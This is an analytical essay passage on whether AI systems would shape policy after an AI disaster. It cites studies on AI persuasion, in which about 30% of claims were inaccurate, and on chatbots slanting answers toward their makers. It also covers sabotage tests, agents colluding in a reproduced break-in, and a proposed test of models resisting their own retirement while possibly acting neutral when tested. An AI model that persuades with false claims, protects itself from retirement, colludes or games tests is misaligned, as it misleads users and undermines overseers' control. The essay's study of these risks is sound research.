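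Much less is known about lobbying. *DOCKET* (2026) is a benchmark for evaluating AI-assisted feedback on proposed US regulations, but it is unclear how much of the feedback agencies receive comes from AI. Officials could easily recognize the form letters that made up most of the comments on the Volcker Rule, but an AI system could write thousands of letters that all looked different.

Investigators also depend on AI. After several incidents in its own hacking tests, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts. A person spending five minutes on each would need about 380 working years. The UK institute used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run its simulations and classify the results, even though Opus 5 was one of the models being tested. An investigator with a stake in the outcome would normally have to step aside, although nothing suggests that this arrangement distorted the findings.

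### How far AI can change people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues.

Conversations with a model were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Models were more persuasive when told to rely on facts and evidence than when told to use stories or appeal to moral values. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimate that AI would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed, but about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate.

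This kind of influence doesn't require the largest models. The researchers trained a small open model to choose its most persuasive replies, which made it as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o that cost far more to run. After a disaster, a trade association or a campaign group could afford to do the same.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and with professional canvassers from a fundraising company. The best human performers could win £1,000.

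| Who tried to persuade | Average change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13.9 |

AI seems to have been more persuasive because it supplied more information. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were poor at noticing false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones. In a separate test with real money, AI raised donations to a charity by about 21 pence out of a possible £1, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers.

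AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. This fading would limit AI's influence on rules that agencies take years to write, but it might not matter if Congress voted while the policy window was still open.

Reaching people is harder than persuading them. The researchers paid participants for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would choose to spend that long arguing with a chatbot about AI policy. If 5% of voters did so and each moved by 12.9 points, average opinion would shift by only about 0.6 points. Supporters of a halt could also use these tools. In all of these experiments, people told the AI what to argue for, so the results don't show what it would choose to do on its own.

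### Models that go easy on their makers

The premise that AI systems would favor continuity has the least support, but there is evidence of a related bias. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories involving those companies. Other AI models then scored how favorable each answer was. The paper measures bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means a model always defends its maker and always condemns the other companies.

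xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. These biases are small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear bias. A user would be unlikely to notice a slant this small in a single conversation, and it took thousands of answers to detect it.

After a disaster, many people would ask a chatbot whether its developer was to blame. But a chatbot's loyalty to one company would not necessarily protect AI as a whole. A rival's chatbot might readily agree that the developer had been reckless, which would support withdrawing that developer's product without restricting the rest of the industry.

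The law may not cover such a slant. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act imposes special duties on systems intended to influence elections or votes. A general chatbot that influences them without being intended to falls outside that category.

### Losing control without a scheming AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control of their institutions without any AI system plotting against them. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because they need people. Wages and other payments for labor make up about 60% of US economic output, workers can strike, and governments depend on citizens for taxes. If AI took over most human work, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people wanted.

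The loss of influence in one area would then spread to others, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, then use the resulting policies to replace more workers. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have a strong reason to keep them in business.

If a disaster happened late in this process, the public would be angry but weak. Voters might demand a halt, but the treasury would depend on AI revenue and the officials drafting the law would depend on AI advice. Human institutions would be much stronger in 2026, so the argument applies mainly to later disasters.

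*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption is a serious weakness here because an early disaster could interrupt that progress.

### Reasons to doubt that AI would defend itself

Tests have found little sign of AI systems acting to protect AI development. UK AISI reports that neither Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. The institute warns that it tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the models may have known they were being tested.

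Misaligned systems might also have conflicting goals. A model that wanted power for itself would have no obvious reason to protect a competitor and might gain by exposing it. Copies of a single model could find it easier to work together, as OpenAI's agents did in the break-in that Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) reproduced in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*. A general halt could give rival systems a common interest, as it would for rival companies, but nobody has shown that the systems would recognize or act on it.

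Human interests could also explain most of what a self-protecting AI might do. Developers already lobby against limits they dislike, and they could train their models to sound reassuring. The users who campaigned to save GPT-4o had their own reasons, such as attachment to the model, so their protest doesn't show that the model tried to recruit them.

Finke and Casper consider three explanations for the bias they found: companies may have intended it, it may be a side effect of training, or the models may have developed a goal of protecting their makers' reputations. Similar explanations would apply to a model that argued against a halt, though the model could also be right.

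| Why a model might argue against a halt | What evidence would support this explanation |
|---|---|
| Its developer intended it | Company records show instructions or training that rewarded such answers |
| It is a side effect of training | The slant follows the opinions in the training data and doesn't depend on whether the halt would affect that model |
| The model is protecting itself | The slant grows when the model's own survival is at stake, even if its developer wants the opposite |
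| The halt is a bad idea | Independent experts reach the same conclusion from the same facts without using AI |

Product retirements would be a good test of whether a model is loyal to its developer or trying to preserve itself, because those goals conflict when the developer wants to retire the model. Researchers could ask the model to advise on its own retirement and on a similar decision about a competitor's product. If it regularly invented reasons to keep itself running but not the competitor's product, loyalty to its developer would be a poor explanation. A model that recognized the test might give misleadingly neutral answers, so researchers would also need to examine advice it had given in ordinary use.

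Finke and Casper suggest that journalists and researchers working on political topics use AI from more than one company, or use no AI. Comparing several models should reveal a bias toward one developer, but it would miss a bias that all the models shared, such as one toward keeping AI in use. A disaster inquiry could detect a shared bias only if some investigators were able to draw their own conclusions from the original records without AI.
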